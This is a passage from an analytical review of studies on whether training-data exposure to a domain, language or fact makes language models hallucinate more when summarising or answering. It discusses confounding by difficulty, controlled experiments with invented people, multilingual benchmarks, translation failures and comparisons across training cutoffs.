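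Part of the effect of length could come from counting whole summaries rather than sentences. A longer article allows a longer summary, and a single error can be enough to make a summary count as hallucinated. If each sentence had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an error, 5 per cent of five-sentence summaries and 18 per cent of twenty-sentence summaries would contain at least one, even though the model was equally reliable per sentence. Lee and colleagues measured the share of unfaithful sentences instead, which may be one reason the longest documents in their test did not have the most errors.

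Rates differed widely between models even on the same articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 3.3 per cent, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10 per cent. The difficulty of the articles cannot explain these gaps. Exposure to the domains is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two Google models, unless Google trained them on very different mixtures of text.

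### Whether difficulty can be defined without the model

To correct for difficulty, researchers have to measure it, and every available measure has some connection with exposure. Vectara gives examples of its two levels of complexity but no rule for telling them apart. The simple example is a magazine-style article about panic attacks, and the complex one is a page from a technical manual about how a chip starts up, full of pin names such as "BTMODE". An engineer who works with the chip might find the manual easier to summarise than the article. Similarly, the manual may be hard for a language model partly because the model's training data contained few texts like it.

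Counts based on the text alone, such as the number of words or of figures per sentence, don't depend on any reader, but they leave out much of what makes a text hard. Measures of vocabulary are also tied to exposure. Some readability formulas, for instance, count the words missing from a list of common ones, and such a list is close to the word-frequency lists that researchers use as a proxy for exposure.

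Human performance is another possible measure of a domain's difficulty, and it doesn't always rise with training frequency. When people had the relevant text in front of them, they answered questions about rare facts more accurately than questions about common ones. But people also find unfamiliar material harder, so the ranking of domains would depend on who took the test. Doctors and lawyers, for example, would disagree about whether medical papers or contracts were harder.

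Measures taken from language models are the most convenient and the most circular. A common one is surprisal, which for a word $w$ in context $c$ is

$$-\log_2 p(w \mid c)$$

Surprisal is 1 bit when a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits when the probability is 1/1,024. Training lowers surprisal on text that resembles the training data, so a high average can mean either that a document is intrinsically unpredictable or that the training data contained few documents like it. A second model's error rate has the same weakness as a measure of difficulty if both models were trained on similar web pages.

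### Controlling for too much

Correcting for difficulty can remove the effect that researchers are trying to measure. In the earlier example in which exposure had no effect, the error rate was 10 per cent for easy documents and 30 per cent for hard ones. The total was 14 per cent for the common domain and 26 per cent for the rare one because the rare domain had more hard documents. Now suppose the figures are the same, but "hard" means that a document contains terms the model does not know well. The rare domain then has more hard documents because the model has trained on so little text about it. More training text would have made many of those documents easy.

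Under this second reading, exposure causes the whole 12-point difference, and difficulty is a mediator, a step through which exposure has its effect. A researcher who compares only documents of equal difficulty will therefore again find no difference, and may wrongly conclude that frequency is irrelevant. The figures alone don't show whether difficulty is a mediator or a confounder.

A simple linear model makes the loss explicit. If $F$ is exposure, $D$ is difficulty and $E$ is the error rate, let

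$$D = d_0 + aF, \qquad E = e_0 + bF + cD$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $b + ac$ as the total effect of exposure. Controlling for $D$ leaves only $b$, the part that does not pass through difficulty. In the example, moving from the rare domain to the frequent one lowers the share of hard documents by 0.6, and a hard document adds 20 points to the error rate. The total effect is therefore 0 − 0.6 × 20 = −12 points, and the controlled estimate is 0.

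This problem especially affects the help hypothesis, according to which familiarity makes documents easier to interpret. Correcting for how well a model understands the terms would remove that mechanism and leave mostly other effects of exposure, including any intrusion of stored knowledge. The corrected comparison would therefore be biased towards the intrusion hypothesis.

Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling only for features fixed before a model reads the document, such as its length, the number of speakers and the amount of numerical data. Summary length and the amount of copying don't qualify, since the model determines both. If models do copy more on unfamiliar subjects, as Ramprasad and colleagues suggest, copying is also a mediator between exposure and hallucination, and controlling for it would hide part of exposure's effect.

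Researchers cannot cleanly correct for technical vocabulary, because the same terms can be hard both inherently and from lack of exposure. They could report the comparison with and without the correction. In the linear model, the true total effect of frequency lies between the two estimates if both kinds of hardness affect errors in the same direction and no other confounder remains.

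## Comparisons that change exposure and keep the material alike

News, medicine and law differ in difficulty as well as exposure, and correcting for difficulty can remove part of the effect of exposure. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying exposure while keeping the material as similar as possible. Some have trained models on invented facts, repeating certain facts more often than others. Others have compared languages with very different amounts of training text, or news from before and after a model's training cutoff.

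### Invented people and uneven exposure

Hu and colleagues argued that a common association can override the information in a prompt, but they did not measure how often anything appeared in the training data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) took up the same argument and set those frequencies directly.

They invented 50 pairs of people, together with fictional institutions and awards, so the models could not have known anything about them beforehand. Call one pair Anna and Ben, and their two institutions Birch and Fern. Each person had 40 training sentences. At the highest "dose", 28 of Ben's sentences linked him to Birch and 2 linked him to Fern, while Anna's had the opposite pattern. The other 10 stated a neutral fact. At the lowest dose, each person had 2 sentences about each institution and 36 neutral ones. In general, the number of sentences for a person's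 stronger association was

$$40 \times (0.05 + 0.65d)$$

with the dose $d$ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For every dose, the researchers reloaded the same starting model and trained its last four layers on all 4,000 sentences, twice over. They used three models with about 3 billion weights each.

The test prompt contained biographies of both people and a question whose correct answer was Anna. Both biographies also mentioned the same institution, either Birch or Fern. The institution was therefore useless for telling the two apart, and any influence it had must have come from training. Tong and colleagues measured that influence as

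$$u = m_{\text{Birch}} - m_{\text{Fern}}, \qquad m = \ell(\text{Ben}) - \ell(\text{Anna})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log probability per token that the model gives to a name. If exposure has no effect, $u$ is zero. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Model | $d$ = 0 | $d$ = 0.25 | $d$ = 0.5 | $d$ = 0.75 | $d$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
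| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The trend was upward in all nine runs, but its size varied about tenfold between models. At the highest dose, Ministral 3's per-token probability for Ben's name, relative to Anna's, was about 1.8 times as high when the biographies mentioned Birch as when they mentioned Fern ($e^{0.564} \approx 1.8$). For Llama 3.2, it was about 1.07 times as high.

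The people, the test prompts and the number of sentences per person were the same at every dose, so difficulty cannot explain the shift. This is good causal evidence for premise 2, that stored knowledge affects how a model uses a text it is given. The biographies also did not contradict anything the model had learned, a case that the experiments with false capitals did not cover.

The experiment provides less support for the intrusion hypothesis. The model's preference can shift without changing its answer, and Fern should pull the model towards Anna, the correct answer, just as Birch pulls it towards Ben. Frequent associations can therefore help or harm, depending on whether they fit the question. An analysis of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about real scientists is consistent with this. When Tong and colleagues blanked out a keyword in the question, such as an award, the balance between the two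 candidate names moved by 0.45 on average where the model had answered wrongly and by 0.50 where it had answered correctly.

The training also differed from pretraining. At the highest exposure level, each strong association appeared 56 times in a short final stage, whereas mentions of a fact in a pretraining corpus are scattered among trillions of other words. The experiment varied exposure to single associations, kept exposure to each person constant, and did not test whole domains.

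### Why common facts can override a document

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on descriptions of 50,000 invented people, each with a date and city of birth, a university and a degree subject. The researchers assigned these details at random, so facts about people mentioned often were inherently no easier or harder than facts about people mentioned rarely.

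In the main version, a person's frequency was inversely proportional to their rank, so the tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the first. The most common 5 per cent of people accounted for about 74 per cent of all mentions, and the rarest 5 per cent for less than 0.5 per cent. Kim and colleagues then gave the models biographies with altered details and asked about those details.

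Frequency alone did not make the models override the biographies. Each training document described its people twice, in different words. When the two descriptions always agreed, the models mostly followed the altered biography, even for people whose details they had learned well. When Kim and colleagues changed 1 per cent of the details in the first description, the models tended to give their stored answers for the most common people but still followed the biography for the rarest. The researchers suggest that contradictions make copying less reliable. With 1 per cent of details wrong, copying from the first description works 99 per cent of the time, so a model does better by relying on memory when its recall of a person is more accurate than that.

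This reproduces the frequency effect that Yu and colleagues found with capital cities, but with no difference in difficulty. It also suggests that two equally common domains could affect a model differently if documents in one contradict themselves more often.

The researchers also tested whether the models could answer questions about new people from a supplied biography. With 1 per cent of details changed and everyone in the corpus equally common, the models answered only 31.5 per cent correctly at the end of training. When some people were common and most were rare, they answered 84.0 per cent correctly. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the model had to keep using the text for rare people, whereas a model that had learned everyone's details well gradually stopped using it. If real corpora work this way, a large domain full of rarely repeated facts, such as local news, could make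 a model more faithful to documents of every kind.

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can undo much of this. Kim and colleagues compared two ordinary pretrained models before and after such tuning. When a text contradicted a stored fact, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer 87 per cent of the time before tuning and 18 per cent afterwards. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 55 and 21 per cent. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the preferences that models acquire in pretraining probably overstate how often users see a stored answer override the text.

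### Changing the share of facts seen once

The singleton bound relates a base model's errors to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) varied that share and measured the effect on hallucination. The models generated statements from what they had learned in training, so a hallucination here is a false statement.

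Miao and Kearns first trained very simple models that predicted each item in a list from the item before it. The training data was 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, varying the share of facts seen once between 15.5 and 99.8 per cent. Lower shares again led to fewer false statements.

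The kind of fact, the format and the amount of training text stayed the same, but the number of different facts varied. If 10,000 training records repeat every fact ten times, the model has only 1,000 facts to learn. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having fewer facts to learn, rather than from learning each one better.

In another experiment, Miao and Kearns repeated a random 5 per cent of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucination by about 40 per cent and left accuracy on direct questions roughly unchanged. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10 per cent. They suggest that the T5 model became overconfident about the repeated facts and wrote those instead of less certain ones. This can happen only when the task leaves the subject open. In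 a summary, the source document sets the subject, so repetition may not reduce hallucination there.

Facts seen once also have a good side. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against data that appeared after the models' knowledge ended. Training sets with more facts seen once led to more correct discoveries. In their theory, the ratio of true to false statements among a model's plausible new ones is

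$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average probability that such a statement is true. If $\gamma$ is one half, the model produces one falsehood for every discovery. The distinction matters less in a summary, where either kind would be unfaithful.

### Thirty languages without a correlation

Comparing languages lets researchers use larger, ready-made models. The task and the type of document can stay the same while the amount of training text varies greatly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 models from six families in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, and the models answered them without seeing the articles. A detector then checked each answer against the source article.

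The share of hallucinated tokens ranged from 5.8 per cent in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has about 18,000 articles, to 16.8 per cent in Hebrew. This share did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but not a larger share.

The detector may account for much of the difference between languages. ul Islam and colleagues corrected its output with the formula

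$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{P}{R} \times \frac{\text{flagged tokens}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged tokens that are really hallucinated and $R$ is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. In Hebrew, the detector caught only 33 per cent of them, so the correction multiplied the raw figure by 2.5. In Sindhi, it caught 69 per cent and the multiplier was 1.2. Working backwards, the detector flagged about 6.7 per cent of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9 per cent in Sindhi. Most of the published gap between the highest and lowest languages therefore comes from the correction.

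For most languages, the researchers estimated $P$ and $R$ from synthetic errors that GPT-4 had inserted. They also had human labels for five languages, where the two sources gave similar rankings of models and languages (a correlation of 0.83). But individual rates could change noticeably. In German, using human labels lowered the multiplier from 1.04 to 0.79, which reduces every estimate by about a quarter.

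The choice of languages makes a correlation harder to find. The 30 languages did not include English, and the researchers left out languages such as Hausa and Tamil because even the best models wrote poorly in them. The articles also differed between languages, so those from smaller Wikipedias may have covered better-known subjects.

In the longer answers, the detector may also count true details as hallucinations if the article omits them, because its training examples included statements that the reference text could neither confirm nor refute. If a model has learned more in a common language and adds more of these details, the errors would hide some of the benefit of greater exposure. Models can also learn a fact from English text and state it in Sindhi, so the amount of Sindhi on the web is a poor measure of exposure to the subject.

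### Higher rates in Danish and Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, supplied the Wikipedia article with each question and judged the answers against it. This task is closer to summarising, although the correct answers were short and appeared word for word in the article. The table shows the percentage of answers in which a detector flagged at least one token.

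| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

The languages fell in the same order for all five models, from the fewest flagged answers in English to the most in Icelandic. This fits the help hypothesis, under which models trained on less text in a language are worse at using a text in that language.

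Thoresen and Smart warn that their detectors may raise too many false alarms in less common languages. They trained a separate detector for each language on answers that GPT-5-mini had altered. The Danish and German detectors correctly classified 89.6 and 89.5 per cent of tokens in test answers of this kind, so detector accuracy does not obviously explain the gap between those two languages. They did not publish equivalent figures for English and Icelandic.

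Tokenisation could magnify false alarms. Tokenisers are trained mainly on common languages and split unfamiliar words into more tokens. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of tokens, independently of one another, it will flag at least one token in about 10 per cent of correct 10-token answers and 26 per cent of correct 30-token ones. An Icelandic answer could therefore look worse than an English one with the same meaning. Measuring the share of flagged tokens reduces this problem but does not remove it. If one wrong name in a ten-word answer takes up five tokens and every other word takes up one, the share is 5 in 14, compared with 1 in 10 if the name were a single token.

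Icelandic still had the highest rates when measured by share of tokens (15 to 36 per cent), and English had the lowest (1 to 3 per cent). Differences in how words are split into tokens are unlikely to produce a gap that large on their own, but false alarms might. Without a human check of the Icelandic answers, the size of the effect remains uncertain, even if its direction is right.

One study tested memory and the other tested reading, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Earlier evidence suggests that frequency usually matters most when a model answers from memory, but in these studies it mattered only when the model had the text. The most likely reason is that the amount of text in a language mainly affects how well a model reads and writes that language, while much of the model's factual knowledge can come from other languages.

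### Translating the same sentences

Translation allows tighter control over content. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia sentences that exist in 101 languages. In one experiment, four specialised translation models and ChatGPT translated from English into 31 other languages, so the output language changed while the source remained the same sort of English text.

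The researchers judged the output against the supplied sentence, but they counted only severe failures. They made small changes to a sentence, such as misspelling a word, and looked for cases in which an acceptable translation became a very bad one. To count, a translation's spBLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, had to fall from above 9 to below 3. The table shows average failure rates in per cent, by how much training text each language has.

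| Model | Little text (7 languages) | Medium (19) | Much text (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| M2M, small | 0.261 | 0.140 | 0 |
| M2M, medium | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0 |
| M2M, large | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0 |

The specialised models failed most often in the languages with the least text. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose model, failed most often in the middle group. All these failures were rare, averaging no more than about three in a thousand sentences. Without deliberate changes to the input, however, the specialised models hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time in some translation directions, mainly those with little training text and those out of English.

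Comparing SMaLL100 with the large M2M model comes close to an experiment on exposure. SMaLL100 learned partly by imitating the large model, but its developers gave it the same number of sentences for every translation direction. It hallucinated less than the large model in the first two groups and slightly more in the third, as one would expect if the balance of the training data mattered. However, SMaLL100 also had a different design and far fewer weights, and Guerreiro and colleagues think the design may discourage hallucination.

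Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence in the same direction. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, they translated the same English conversations into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin and reported the fewest hallucinations in Mandarin, the language with the most training text. There was no source document, and many of the "hallucinations" were irrelevant replies. The automatic scores are also inconsistent. GPT-3.5 scored higher for logical consistency in Mandarin than in Hindi on one set of conversations (81 against 42) but lower on the other (27 against 55).

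Even a flawless comparison of languages would be a limited guide to differences between domains. A model trained on little Icelandic may not have learned the grammar, whereas a model trained on few statutes in English has still learned English from other text. Any benefit of exposure is therefore likely to be larger between languages than between domains within one language.

### News from before and after the training cutoff

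A model cannot have learned about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Comparing articles from the same outlet published before and after that date would therefore vary the model's exposure to the events and documents while keeping the domain and format the same.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, but they asked models to judge whether short news descriptions were true or false, without an article to read. Each true description had a negated version, and a model passed only if it judged both correctly. The table gives the results in per cent.

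| Model | True news, before / after | Negated news, before / after | Both correct, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74 / 75 | 46 / 42 | 26 / 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48 / 35 | 58 / 72 | 19 / 15 |
| Phi-3 mini | 14 / 9 | 97 / 98 | 12 / 8 |

(The paper's text gives 13 per cent instead of 15 for Llama 3.2 3B.) Alessa and colleagues conclude that the models hallucinate more about events after the cutoff. The figures in the last column fall for all three models, but random guessing would get both versions right 25 per cent of the time, and only one of the six figures is higher than that. The average of the other two columns barely changes. It falls from 60 to 58.5 per cent for Llama 3 8B, rises from 53 to 53.5 for Llama 3.2 3B and falls from 55.5 to 53.5 for Phi-3 mini. Much of the apparent loss for Llama 3.2 3B comes from the model answering "false" more often.

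The material was not closely matched either. The older articles came from 27 American publications between 2016 and 2020, and the newer ones came from a different collection that covered only politics. The paper also examined summaries for changes in tone and emphasis, but it did not compare summaries of articles from before and after the cutoff.

The small test on the university protests of April 2024, in which models added little to the supplied facts, is closer to summarising. A proper test would use many articles from one outlet on both sides of the cutoff. The same annotators would check all the summaries without knowing the articles' dates. If models insert remembered facts about events, true additions should become rarer after the cutoff. If they insert wording typical of news, the date should make little difference. Annotators would need to count outdated additions separately, since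 these also come from stored knowledge.
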